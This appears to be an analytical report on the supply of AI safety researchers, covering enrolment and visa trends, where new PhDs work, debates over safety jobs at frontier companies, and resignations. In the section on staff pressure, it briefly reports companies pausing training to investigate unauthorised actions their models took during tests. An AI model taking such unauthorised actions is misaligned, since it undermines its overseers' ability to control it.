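Computer science enrolment can fall without fewer people learning ML. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts graduates in "AI software" subjects, which include applied mathematics and programming as well as AI. The number of master's graduates in these subjects rose by 17% between 2023 and 2024. The number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22% between 2022 and 2024, from 362 to 442. Both figures cover people who enrolled before the decline, so they can't show what later students will choose. Undergraduate engineering enrolment is also growing, and engineers who are good at mathematics can learn ML later, as many people who moved into safety did.

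### Why are fewer students enrolling?

The causes seem to differ by degree level. Undergraduates appear to be reacting to the job market, while visa problems are probably the main reason master's programmes have shrunk. The fall in doctoral students is harder to explain, because applications have risen.

Employment among the youngest software developers has declined since 2024, and Stanford HAI treats falling enrolment as a response to this. ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) also reported slower hiring of entry-level developers. Students took time to react. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the number of computer science majors kept rising until 2024. The University of Michigan had 2,503 of them at its peak in autumn 2023, more than three times as many as ten years earlier. Enrolment there is now down 48%, according to MarketWatch.

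Students are still going to college but picking subjects other than computing. Undergraduate computing at four-year institutions shrank by 8.1% in autumn 2025. Visas can't explain much of this decline, because international undergraduate numbers fell by only 0.3% in 2025–26, according to *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students* (2026), from the Institute of International Education. A general loss of interest in university can't explain it either, because in autumn 2026 total undergraduate enrolment grew slightly and health subjects at four-year colleges grew by 6.2%.

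At some universities, though, the department decides how many students enrol. California Magazine attributed the dip at Berkeley to a limit on places. A department that turned away qualified applicants during the boom may still fill its places when far fewer people apply, or may shrink on purpose because its classes had become too large. A fall in enrolment at a popular department is therefore weak evidence of what students want.

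Master's programmes depend far more on students from abroad. IIE found that the number of international master's students fell by 22% across all subjects in 2025–26. Nonresidents, meaning foreign students without permanent residence, earned 67% of the master's degrees in AI software subjects in 2024. If the same share applies to computing as a whole, a 22% fall in their numbers would reduce enrolment by 0.67 × 22% ≈ 15%, even if no American students left. Graduate computing enrolment actually fell by 14.0%.

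The data are too uncertain to support such a close match. The National Student Clearinghouse's *Fall Undergraduate Enrollment Shows Overall Growth Despite Decline at Private Colleges* (2026) reports that the number of international graduate students fell by 5.9% in autumn 2025, while the institute's figure for the same group was 13%. If the lower figure is right, causes other than the loss of international students explain more of the decline. But the number of Indian graduate students fell by 34%, and computing programmes that relied on them must have lost a larger share of their students than the average programme.

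In autumn 2026, the institute surveyed about 800 colleges on why international enrolment was still falling. *International Student Enrollment Down 9% in Fall 2026* (Alonso, 2026) reports that 88% mentioned problems with visa applications, 70% travel restrictions, 60% students choosing other countries and 45% costs. These are the views of administrators, who can see visa delays more easily than they can see why someone never applied. The job market probably deters foreign students as well, since many borrow for a master's degree in the hope of an American salary.

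Doctoral applications to the fixed group of departments rose 78% between 2022 and 2025, according to figures from the Computing Research Association. Applications from abroad grew from 15,469 to 29,071, and domestic ones from 4,444 to 6,419. The survey counts applications, not people, so some of the increase may come from anxious applicants applying to more departments each. Still, there is little sign of a shortage of interest. Across all the departments that replied, there were about eight applications for every offer.

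The number of doctoral students probably fell because departments offered fewer places, or because more of the people they admitted didn't enrol. About 53% of offers in 2025 led to enrolment, but without the same figure for 2024 we can't tell how much each reason contributed. If an admitted applicant can't get a visa in July, the place often stays empty because the other good candidates have gone elsewhere by then.

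Cuts to research funding are a plausible reason for departments to offer fewer places. American doctoral students in computing usually receive a salary and free tuition, often paid for by their professor's research grants. The federal government cancelled many research grants in 2025, which gave departments good reason to be cautious about five-year commitments. The number of new graduate students in science, engineering and health also fell by about 10% that year, according to a National Science Foundation survey reported in *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year* (Quinn, 2026). A drop across so many subjects suggests that problems specific to computing are only part of the explanation. But the survey includes master's students, and none of these sources separates the effect of grants from that of visas.

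Departments also have fewer people to supervise students. In the fixed group, the number of assistant professors fell by 6.6% in 2025 and the number of full professors by 5.4%. The Computing Research Association found that 90% of responding departments had lost at least one faculty member. Departments expect to hire about 11.5% more assistant professors next year, which would eventually let them admit more students if they carry out those plans.

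New caps on federal loans to graduate students can't have caused the 2025 drop, because they took effect only in the 2026–27 academic year. They may have contributed to the decline in master's students since then. Palmer and Knott reported that Matthew Holsapple, who directs research at the Clearinghouse, said the Clearinghouse could not yet tell from its data whether the caps had contributed.

### When will the smaller intake affect the number of graduates?

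A smaller intake affects the job market when its students graduate. A master's degree takes one or two years, so master's students who started in 2025 will graduate in 2026 or 2027. Most bachelor's students who started that year will finish in 2029, and most doctoral students around 2030 or 2031.

The doctoral figures allow a rough check on this delay. The fixed group had 10,056 computer science doctoral students in 2025 and has recently taken in around 1,600 a year. Dividing the total by the yearly intake suggests that students stay about six years on average. The Computing Research Association likewise expects the smaller intake to reduce the number of new PhD graduates in the early 2030s.

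It also suggests that the record of 1,351 doctorates may be at or near the peak. The intake figures leave room for further growth. The 2020 intake was about 1,230, and the intakes of 2021 and 2024 were both nearly 40% larger. Most students who started in those two years have not graduated. Unless many more of them drop out than in earlier years, the number of new doctorates should stay high until about 2029. The departments' forecasts don't show a fall either. The 86 departments that gave an estimate expect to award an average of 23 doctorates next year, while the 109 that reported doctorates this year awarded an average of 20. The two groups differ, so this is only weak evidence of growth.

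Some graduating classes in computer science are already shrinking. Stanford awarded 70 fewer bachelor's degrees in the subject in 2026 than the year before, a drop of almost 14% (Bensen, 2026, *Fewer computer science students graduate from Stanford. What comes next?*). At Carleton College in Minnesota, where students choose a major by the end of their second year, the present final-year class has 73 computer science majors and the class below has 34, according to MarketWatch. Unless more students switch into the subject, the college will award about half as many computer science degrees in 2028 as in 2027. Carleton is small, but comparing successive classes in this way gives a fairly good forecast for any university that publishes numbers by year of study.

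The delay can mislead people who plan training for safety researchers. If they go by the number of graduates, they will see a plentiful supply for several more years. If they expand training only when that number falls, in 2030 or so, they will be responding to decisions that students and departments made in 2025, and enrolment may be rising again by then. Aaron Reed, who runs Neumont University in Utah, told MarketWatch that falling enrolment and renewed demand could eventually produce a shortage of graduates. Reed has an obvious interest in saying so, but students who choose subjects by today's job market can easily overshoot.

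### How many safety researchers would be lost?

Nobody publishes the share of new computer science PhDs who go into AI safety, so suppose, for illustration, that it is 2%. With 1,351 new PhDs a year, the field gains about 27 people (1,351 × 0.02). If a 15% smaller intake later cuts the number of new PhDs by 15%, to about 1,148, the field gains about 23 people, four fewer each year.

Raising the share from 2% to 3% has a larger effect:

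| New doctors | Share entering safety | People entering safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1,351 | 2% | 27 |
| 1,148 | 2% | 23 |
| 1,351 | 3% | 41 |
| 1,148 | 3% | 34 |

Raising the share of new PhD graduates who go into safety by one percentage point adds about 14 people in the full cohort and 11 in the smaller one. To make up for the smaller cohort exactly, the share would have to rise from 2% to 2 / 0.85 ≈ 2.35%, or from one graduate in 50 to about one in 43.

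The comparison slightly favours conversion, because it sets a 50% increase in the share, from 2% to 3%, against a fall of only 15% in the cohort. However, the share is easier to change than the size of the cohort. People in AI safety can offer courses, advice and paid placements to students who are already enrolled, but they have little influence over how many students American universities admit. A starting share of 2% also leaves a lot of room for growth.

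The 63 departments in the fixed group are only part of the supply. All the departments that replied awarded 1,909 computer science doctorates. If 2% of those graduates entered safety, that would be 38 people, and a 15% fall would mean about six fewer. Bachelor's graduates matter too, since many contributors to empirical safety work are software engineers. If one in a thousand of the fixed group's 32,266 bachelor's graduates entered safety, that would be 32 people, and a 12.9% fall would again mean about four fewer. This share is also invented, but even a very low rate can matter when the pool is so large.

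These losses are small compared with the field's growth. If technical safety research had about 600 full-time staff in 2025 and was growing by 30% a year, it was adding about 180 people a year. At the same rate, it would be adding around 500 a year by 2030, when the smaller doctoral cohort arrives, and losing four or six of them would be hard to notice. The field may not keep growing so fast, but growth would have to slow a great deal before the size of the 2025 intake mattered.

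The calculation also assumes that the missing students would have been as likely to enter safety as those who still enrol. Students who avoid computer science because programming jobs have become scarce were probably attracted by the salary. Those who enrol anyway may be more interested in research, and some may care about where AI is heading. In that case the share entering safety would rise as the cohort shrank, and the loss would be less than four. The opposite could happen with doctoral students if a department short of money cuts places in safety first, for instance because the grants for it are newer. No survey of students has tested either possibility.

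Graduates may also be more willing to consider safety research when ordinary programming jobs are scarce. That would raise the number of applicants, but not necessarily the number of researchers, because a shortage of mentors already limits how many newcomers the field can train.

### Migration and visas

Nonresidents made up 64.1% of new computer science doctoral students in 2025 (1,798 of 2,803) at the departments that replied, according to the Computing Research Association. Departments did not know the status of 225 of these students, and leaving them out raises the share to about 70%. If a quarter of the nonresidents stopped coming and nobody took their places, the intake would shrink by 16% (0.64 × 25%), slightly more than it fell in 2025.

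So many people apply for doctorates that departments could fill many of the places left empty because of visa rules, if they knew early enough. Visa rules may therefore affect who gets a doctorate more than how many people do. If a department replaces a very good applicant from abroad with its next choice, its enrolment stays the same, but it may have lost someone who would have become a leading researcher.

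IIE found that the number of international doctoral students rose by 3% in 2025–26, across all subjects, while the number of master's students fell sharply. Doctoral students usually don't pay for their degrees, which makes the risk of coming easier to accept. But the doctoral total includes many people who arrived years ago. The total number of international graduate students fell by another 15% in autumn 2026, and the early figures don't show how much of that fall was in doctoral students.

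The strongest claim about migration comes from Stanford HAI's AI Index, which reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has dropped by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. The figures come from Zeki, a company that identifies AI specialists through their papers, datasets and models, and counts them as having moved when their country changes.

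The Index measures movement as net flow, the number of people who arrive minus the number who leave. Net flow for the United States fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025, so more people were still arriving than leaving. This doesn't show that arrivals fell by the same percentage, because net flow also drops when more people leave. For example, if arrivals fall from 100 to 70 and departures rise from 20 to 54, net flow falls from 80 to 16. That is an 80% drop, although arrivals have fallen by only 30%.

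The chart's net migration figures seem to be people per month, because they are 12-month averages and every value is a multiple of one-twelfth. If so, the United States gained about 310 specialists in 2025, compared with about 3,900 a year at the peak. Zeki counted some 220,000 AI authors and inventors in the country, so even at its peak net migration added less than 2% a year to that number.

But the method probably misses the most important route, because a student who leaves Delhi for a doctorate in California and publishes a first paper there enters the data as an American author and never counts as a migrant. Enrolment figures track newcomers better than the Index does, though the Index is better for established researchers. Zeki's data also leave out talent in China, so they show little about exchanges between the two countries with the most AI research. A move shows up only through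 new work, so some moves from late 2025 may not have appeared yet.

The decline in movement to the United States has no matching rise elsewhere in the data. In 2025 Britain's net gain was about five people a month, Saudi Arabia's three and Denmark's two, while Canada and Germany lost more than they gained. India's net loss was about 17 a month, far less than in earlier years. The simplest explanation is that many researchers who would once have moved to the United States are now staying home, though some may have gone to countries outside the dataset, such as China.

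Foreign graduates who stay in the United States to work usually begin through optional practical training (OPT), which lets them take temporary jobs in their field and which science and technology graduates can extend. In autumn 2026 the number of people on OPT fell by 6%, the first fall in five years, according to Alonso. One likely reason is that for months the government stopped processing applications from people whose countries were under the Trump administration's travel ban. The administration has also proposed that colleges pay at least $70,000 for each student who applies. Few colleges would pay that for many students, and 95% of colleges surveyed said prospective students would look elsewhere if the government limited OPT.

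Most foreign graduates who want to stay longer need an employer to sponsor them for a work visa, often an H-1B. In September 2025 President Trump announced a $100,000 fee for new H-1B petitions. A frontier AI company can easily afford this, but for a safety nonprofit with nine staff it might equal the cost of another junior employee. If such costs last, they will tend to push foreign researchers towards large companies or towards safety organisations in other countries.

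Most people with new computing doctorates from American departments have so far taken their first job in the United States. The Computing Research Association found that 93% of the 1,472 whose location was known did so, while 23 went to China, 20 to the European Union and 4 to India. The true share who stayed may be lower, because departments had lost track of another 621 and people who leave the country are probably harder to trace. All of these people graduated before the changes to OPT in 2026.

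Chinese students have been less affected than Indian ones. IIE counted 114,043 Chinese graduate students in 2025–26, 5% fewer than the year before, and the number of Chinese graduates on OPT fell by only 1%. Together with the small number of new PhD graduates who took jobs in China, this suggests there had been no mass departure by the 2025–26 academic year. These figures don't show how many Chinese researchers stay for a whole career. The survey records only the first job, and doesn't report it by nationality.

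The worldwide supply of safety researchers depends on whether would-be researchers leave the field or just work in another country. Someone who studies in Toronto or Zurich instead of Berkeley can still do safety research, and Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the largest employers in the field. If they do, the United States has one fewer safety researcher, but the worldwide number stays the same. The loss is greater if the student stays in a place with no safety group and no one to learn from, or never gets a research degree. Most colleges say students are choosing other countries, but the AI Index finds few countries gaining many researchers.

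## What does hiring by AI companies do to safety research?

About three in five new computing PhDs in the United States take their first job at a company. Safety researchers who join a frontier AI company can use models and computing power that few outsiders can match. This hiring takes supervisors away from universities and leaves fewer independent experts to check the companies' claims. Safety researchers disagree about whether these jobs make AI less dangerous, and much of the evidence fits both views.

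### Where do new PhDs go?

The share of new PhDs who go to companies fell until 2024 and then mostly recovered. According to Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report*, all the growth in new AI PhDs between 2022 and 2024 went to academia, reversing a decade-long shift towards industry. The Computing Research Association found a similar change in a fixed group of departments, where industry's share of new PhDs fell from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024, then rose to 61.4% in 2025.

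| New PhDs | Industry | Academia |
|---|---|---|
| AI, United States and Canada, 2024 | 62.8% | 31.6% |
| All computing, fixed group, 2024 | 54.8% | 40.1% |
| All computing, fixed group, 2025 | 61.4% | 33.1% |
| All computing, every department that replied, 2025 | 61.7% | 32.2% |

The AI Index figures stop in 2024, when academia's share in the fixed group was at its highest, so the shift towards academia may already be over. The shift was also modest by historical standards, since about 63% of new AI PhDs went to industry in 2024, compared with more than 60% in 2018.

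Stanford HAI also reports that industry's share of new AI PhDs "stayed flat" from 2022 to 2024, which can't be true if academia took all the growth. If 62.75% of the 442 new PhDs in 2024 went to industry, that is about 277 people. The same number would have been 77% of the 362 new PhDs in 2022. Most likely, the number going to industry stayed flat while the share fell.

The AI Index counts only AI specialists, while the Computing Research Association's figures above cover every branch of computing but only American universities. AI specialists are closer to the group that technical safety teams recruit from, and in 2024 they went to industry more often than computing PhDs in general. We would expect this when AI companies are hiring so heavily, but the two samples differ too much for us to measure the gap.

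Academia's share of graduates can also fall while the number it hires barely changes. The fixed group awarded 1,164 computer science doctorates in 2024 and 1,351 in 2025. If the shares for all computing apply to these graduates, the number going to industry rose from about 640 to 830, while the number going to academia fell only slightly, from about 470 to 450. Companies seem to have absorbed all the growth in the record graduating class.

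The percentages leave out 578 of the 2,093 people who received American computing doctorates in 2025, because their departments didn't know what jobs they took. Industry's true share could be anywhere from 45%, if none of them went to companies, to 72%, if all of them did. It is probably above the middle of that range, because a department can find a former student more easily on a university's website than inside a large company.

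A first job is also a poor guide to a career. Many academic first jobs are postdoctoral posts that last two or three years, and some people then leave for companies. Neither source identifies safety researchers, so someone who detects fraud for a bank and someone who studies deception in Anthropic's models both count as industry. Governments hired only 44 of the 1,515 people whose jobs were known, across all kinds of computing work, so few of these graduates can have gone straight to a government safety institute.

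### What draws researchers to companies?

The most obvious attraction of AI companies is money, especially shares, which universities and nonprofits can't offer. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November 2026 and has since slipped closer to $1 trillion. At $1 trillion, a one-millionth stake is worth $1 million.

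Even the richest safety nonprofits can't close the pay gap with frontier AI companies. Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research, has a grant of up to $160 million from the foundation Coefficient Giving, which calls it its largest AI safety grant ever in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution promises pay well above the norms for nonprofits and universities, but says it won't match the shares that frontier companies offer. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share offering alone raised more than $81 billion, which is about 500 times the grant.

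Companies also have far more computing power. Resolution plans to buy enough for small and medium-sized experiments, and plans no large training runs. A researcher there can test whether a change in training makes a small model more honest, but would need a company to test it on the largest models.

OpenAI researchers also have models months ahead of anything the public can use, according to *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, an essay by Chandar and Frazier (2026). OpenAI estimates that its median researcher has AI agents doing the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for every day of human labour. If that is even roughly right, the best research tools are now inside the companies too, so someone who stays at a university works more slowly as well as earning less.

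As models become more dangerous, outsiders may find it harder to get access to them. In its launch announcement, Resolution expects companies to keep some of their best models from wide release for long periods. Companies may refuse to share these models with independent groups that haven't spent heavily on security, or may be unable to share them at all if someone else has a say in who gets access.

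Some people join AI companies because they care about safety. Nolan reports that former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic mainly because they thought OpenAI was not taking safety seriously enough, and that most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community. They saw the company as a place to do safety work with better resources and more influence.

### What do universities lose?

Chandar, of Stanford, and Frazier, of the University of Texas, call the concentration of AI expertise in companies the "Silicon Tower". They think professors and students are leaving universities for AI companies, and that society may lose the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build. They have seen friends and colleagues leave their own universities. This is good evidence that departures happen, but it comes from two prominent universities, so we can't tell from it how common departures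 are elsewhere. Nor can we tell from the finding that 90% of computing departments had lost at least one faculty member, since people also retire or move to other universities.

The most direct loss when a professor leaves for an AI company is the supervision of PhD students. The typical programme in the Computing Research Association's fixed group awards about 0.45 doctorates a year for each tenure-track professor. At that rate, a department that doesn't replace a professor will produce four or five fewer PhDs over ten years. If the professor specialised in safety and their students mostly stayed in the field, that could mean four fewer safety researchers. If the department hires a replacement from another part of computing, it will produce as many PhDs as before, but safety research will still lose most of those four researchers.

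Teaching reaches more people than doctoral supervision but probably matters less for the number of safety researchers. A professor who teaches ML to 200 students a year reaches 2,000 in a decade. If one in a thousand enters safety (the invented rate used earlier for bachelor's graduates), the course produces two researchers. Other staff can also usually take over a lecture course, but few can supervise a doctorate on a specialised subject.

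These losses take years to appear, while the company gets an experienced researcher straight away. So whether the move helps safety on balance depends partly on how soon the most dangerous systems arrive. If they are three years away, a student who starts a doctorate now won't finish in time, and the professor's own research matters more. If they are 20 years away, the students the professor would have trained could contribute far more than the professor.

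The effect on independent expertise is harder to measure. Governments, courts and journalists need people who understand frontier models and don't depend on the companies that make them. An academic who joins OpenAI may understand its models better than before but can no longer give the public a disinterested opinion of them.

Nonprofits also draw academics away from universities. The mathematician Daniel Murfet gave up a tenured post to work on alignment at Timaeus, a nonprofit, and then helped to found Resolution. The move made him a full-time AI safety researcher, and he can still criticise the AI companies.

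### The case for taking a safety job at a frontier company

Some safety research is very difficult to do outside AI companies. To find out when a model learned to deceive its users, a researcher might need saved copies of the model from different stages of training, the training data, and permission to rerun part of the training with changes. Outsiders can usually test only the finished model. Even Resolution, whose founders decided against joining a company, accepts that some problems are best tackled from inside one, and that a company job would have solved its difficulties with access, security and "visibility into training".

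Most published safety research comes from outside the frontier companies. In a study of the three largest ML conferences, researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic worked on at most 232 of the 2,328 safety papers, or about 10%, even assuming that no paper involved more than one of the companies. Their true share of safety research is higher, because much of their work never reaches a conference, but the figure shows that people can do a great deal without working for a frontier company.

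Supporters also argue that insiders can change how a company builds its models. Geoffrey Irving, one of Resolution's founders, played an important early part in establishing reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI and DeepMind, and it is now the main alignment method in use. By contrast, Resolution's founders admit that none of the existing nonprofits working on alignment theory has yet affected how companies train frontier models. A good method is of little use unless the people training the models adopt it, and they are more likely to do so if its inventor is a colleague.

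Staff can also act as a group to put pressure on their employers. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic then took steps to pause training, partly in response to such concerns. Another reason was that the companies needed to investigate unauthorised actions their models had taken during tests. But on August 28 OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

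There is a simpler argument as well. If a company is going to build very powerful AI anyway, it had better employ people who know how to make it safe. But a particular researcher's decision makes a difference only if the company couldn't otherwise have hired someone just as good. Suppose an experienced researcher would do 10 units of useful safety work a year at a company and 6 at a university, while the company's next choice would do 8 at the company and 3 elsewhere:

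| Who takes the company job | Work at the company | Work elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The experienced researcher | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| The next choice | 8 | 6 | 14 |

In this example, the field does better if the experienced researcher stays at the university, even though that person would do more at the company and is the better candidate for the job. This is because the next choice gains more from the company's resources (5 units, against 4 for the experienced researcher). Different numbers could change the answer, and nobody has measured these quantities. Showing that safety researchers are more productive inside companies is therefore not enough to show that hiring them benefits the field.

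### The case against

One objection is that safety staff help their employers build powerful AI sooner, because methods like reinforcement learning from human feedback also make better products. Nolan reports that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic deny that safety and capability inherently conflict, because their more powerful models also tend to follow users' intentions better. Critics can accept this and still worry, since a model that follows instructions better sells better, and the extra revenue funds the next model.

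A rough calculation can compare the harm a safety researcher does by speeding up an AI company with the good their safety work does. Suppose 1,100 people work on safety worldwide, so the field loses 1,100 person-days of preparation if dangerous AI arrives one working day sooner. Suppose also that only one company, with 5,000 employees, could build it, and that every employee contributes equally to its progress. One employee's work over a 250-day year then brings the date forward by 250 / 5,000 = 0.05 days, and the field loses 55 person-days. A safety researcher who sped up the company by that much while doing 250 days of useful safety work would still do more good than harm. The harm would be greater only if they sped it up by more than four and a half times as much as the average employee.

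This makes the objection look weak for a typical safety job. But contributions to AI progress are very unequal, and someone who invents a method that makes models much more useful could easily exceed the threshold. The calculation also treats a day at a company as equal to a day anywhere else. It leaves out the preparation time governments would lose, and overstates the harm if a rival would have built the same system at about the same time. It can't settle the question, but it suggests that the objection is much stronger against some kinds of safety work than others.

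Safety staff may also make a company look more responsible than it is. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this "align-washing". A company can point to its alignment work to convince people that it takes safety seriously, and so avoid stricter rules. This can happen even when the work is excellent and everyone involved is honest. The post also objects to sending talented engineers to OpenAI and Anthropic, where they may end up building products.

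The remaining objection is about independence. Irving worked at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind, then became chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, and later helped found Resolution. In the launch announcement, he and his co-founders give two reasons for staying outside the companies. The first is that "we might need to yell". They hope to make alignment work, but they may find only obstacles, and "it is easier to be loud from the outside". The second is that most safety research at the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, nearly all of them experimental. They think someone who joined to try something different would struggle to avoid being drawn into urgent work on the next model.

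The argument about narrow research seems the stronger of the two, because it would apply even if companies let their staff publish everything. A company that plans to release a model in three months will want its safety team to test that model. A proof about how training behaves in general could take years and might never help. An outside organisation can attempt such a proof anyway, and Resolution hopes to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff doing this kind of work within two years, which would make it one of the largest employers in the field.

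Irving's career also shows what a government post can offer. The British institute's Alignment Team, several of whose researchers are moving to Resolution, ran a £30 million programme of alignment research. Few universities could have organised one that large. But civil servants usually can't campaign in public, so the argument for speaking out loudly applies more to nonprofits than to governments.

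Nonprofits aren't fully independent either. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now. Resolution expects the OpenAI Foundation and people who made fortunes from Anthropic's share offering to provide a large amount of new money for AI safety. It also needs access to the companies' models. A nonprofit that relied on Anthropic for its best research tools, and on Anthropic's early employees for donations, might find it difficult to criticize the company.

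Irving, at least, has been willing to. He was among the signatories of a public statement against the company in November 2026.

### "Not a safe AI company"

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The statement concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Anthropic warns that this could escape human control, it argues, "yet races to build it first". It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". The organisers made three specific charges, according to Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*:

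- Anthropic warns the public about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as one of its main advantages.
- In February 2026 it weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety commitments, by dropping its promises to pause even if its rivals didn't.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The statement accuses Anthropic of using its safety reputation to attract employees as well as investors. If that is right, each respected safety researcher who joins makes it easier to recruit others, including people who will work on capabilities.

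More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24. They included safety researchers such as Dylan Hadfield-Menell of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as well as Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Support from people who disagree about so much else is striking, but it adds little evidence for the particular charges. Many of the signatories are mathematicians, lawyers or novelists with no obvious inside knowledge of Anthropic, and a few run AI companies of their own.

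Later that month, an Anthropic spokesperson defended the company to Nolan, saying it had set out to create "a race to the top on safety". Anthropic would push its rivals to compete on safety by showing that a careful company can also succeed commercially. In September, during an earlier dispute, a spokesperson told City AM that the world would benefit if companies had a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate how quickly they release powerful models.

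There is some support for the idea of a race to the top. Critics have called OpenAI's framework for severe risks derivative of Anthropic's policy, and if OpenAI did copy it, Anthropic influenced a rival as it hoped. But if rivals imitate Anthropic's commitments, they may also feel free to drop their own promises once Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause, and a defence of the overall strategy doesn't answer that objection.

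Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". His account shows how far relations have broken down, but it covers only people he knows. Other safety researchers still choose to work at Anthropic, and nobody has published a poll of the field on whether they should.

### Are companies publishing less safety research?

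If safety staff were gaining influence, we might expect safety to make up a growing share of what their companies publish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) tested this by collecting 59 research posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, up to 2025. A language model estimated from each title how likely the work was to be about safety. The paper then fitted a curve for each company to show how safety's share had changed.

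Safety's share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell at Anthropic, the opposite of what many people in the field would have guessed. The author called Anthropic's decline "very robust" and concluded that its reputation as the safety company mostly reflects its work around 2023.

But the samples are small. Anthropic published about 17 posts a year, so if the true share of safety posts were 50%, chance alone could easily move a single year's figure by 20 percentage points either way. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, so one extra safety post in an average year would move that year's share by much more than a real change in staffing might. The fitted curves combine several years, which reduces this problem but can't remove it.

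Safety's share of a company's publications can fall without the company doing less safety research. If a company publishes 10 safety posts and 5 others one year, then 10 safety posts and 15 others a few years later, safety's share falls from 67% to 40%. Something similar may have happened at Anthropic, where McAleese's estimate of technical safety staff rose from 15 in 2022 to 40 in 2025, while the company grew very rapidly. The author also suggests that staff who build products such as Claude Code, a programming tool, may have begun to publish more.

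The comparison between companies is weaker evidence than the trends, partly because a post on a company's front page usually takes more effort and gets more attention than an entry in an index of papers. The author has also heard from safety researchers at Google DeepMind that they find it harder to get resources or approval to publish. If so, the published share would understate their work. Even a perfect measure of publications wouldn't show whether anyone at the company acted on the findings.

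### Do closed teams and resignations show that insiders are losing?

OpenAI has opened and closed several safety teams. It created the Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI far more intelligent than people, then dissolved it in May 2024 after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. In October 2024 it closed its AGI Readiness team, which studied how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. It formed a Mission Alignment team in September 2024 and disbanded it in early 2026.

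These closures are consistent with the former researcher's estimate that OpenAI's AGI safety staff fell from about 30 to 16 by August 2024. They also weaken the argument that insiders can change practice, since a company can close a team as easily as it creates one. But members of a closed team may continue its work on other teams, and by 2026 OpenAI had about 200 people working on safety, broadly defined. To tell a reorganisation from a cut, we would need to know what each person did afterwards and how much computing power they had, which the companies rarely publish.

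Departures are also hard to interpret. Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, left in August 2026 after less than a year, one of several prominent exits in a few weeks, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI's head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* (2026). Mrinank Sharma, a safety lead at Anthropic, warned that the world was in peril when he resigned, and planned to study poetry. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* mentions three other people who had recently left Anthropic, including the safety researcher Dylan Scandinaro, all of whom seemed to be staying in or around the AI industry. Sharma's exit took a researcher out of the field, but a safety researcher who moves to another company may do the same work as before, as Leike did when he left OpenAI for Anthropic.

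Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 attracted more attention than any other. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked previously. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were caught in a race because they believed no rival would be as careful. He urged other researchers to consider demanding different conditions.

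Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, rather than on safety, so his departure took someone away from capabilities research. He had been at Anthropic for only four months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before he would have received any of his Anthropic shares, though he still had shares in OpenAI. Leaving at that point is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but it doesn't show that his assessment was correct.

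His account is also less damning than the headlines suggested. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". As The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out, he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, not that it was fake. His warning is a forecast that could be right even if every safety team at Anthropic is doing its job well.

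Two senior safety researchers who still worked at Anthropic publicly supported parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and wrote that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that researchers only have methods that can "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour. Their posts are evidence against the strongest version of the independence objection, since both criticised their employer's position without leaving first. The posts don't show that a junior employee could do the same, or that staff can reveal a specific problem with an unreleased model.

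Public resignations can't show how common such doubts are. If 10% of a company's 5,000 employees leave each year (an invented but ordinary rate), 500 people go and the public hears from a handful. People with a warning to give are much more likely to write about leaving than people who have found a better job. Those who stay silent may be content or waiting for their shares. Three former Anthropic employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had struggled at times to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Their accounts are more informative than a single post, but people who agree to talk to a reporter aren't a random sample either.

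People who leave also lose the access that made the job valuable. Coxon spoke to protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and he can describe what the company was like in the summer of 2026, but he can't see the models it has trained since.

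## How do people get into AI safety work?

A fellowship has become the usual way into technical AI safety research, often after a degree, a short course or a few years as an engineer. The leading fellowships reject more than 90% of applicants, and choose almost at random among those near the cut-off. MATS, one of the largest, says that 75% of its earlier fellows now work in the field. Other programmes probably place a much smaller share. If they all matched MATS's rate, fellowships would produce more new safety workers in 2026 than McAleese counted in the whole field in 2025.

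### The main routes

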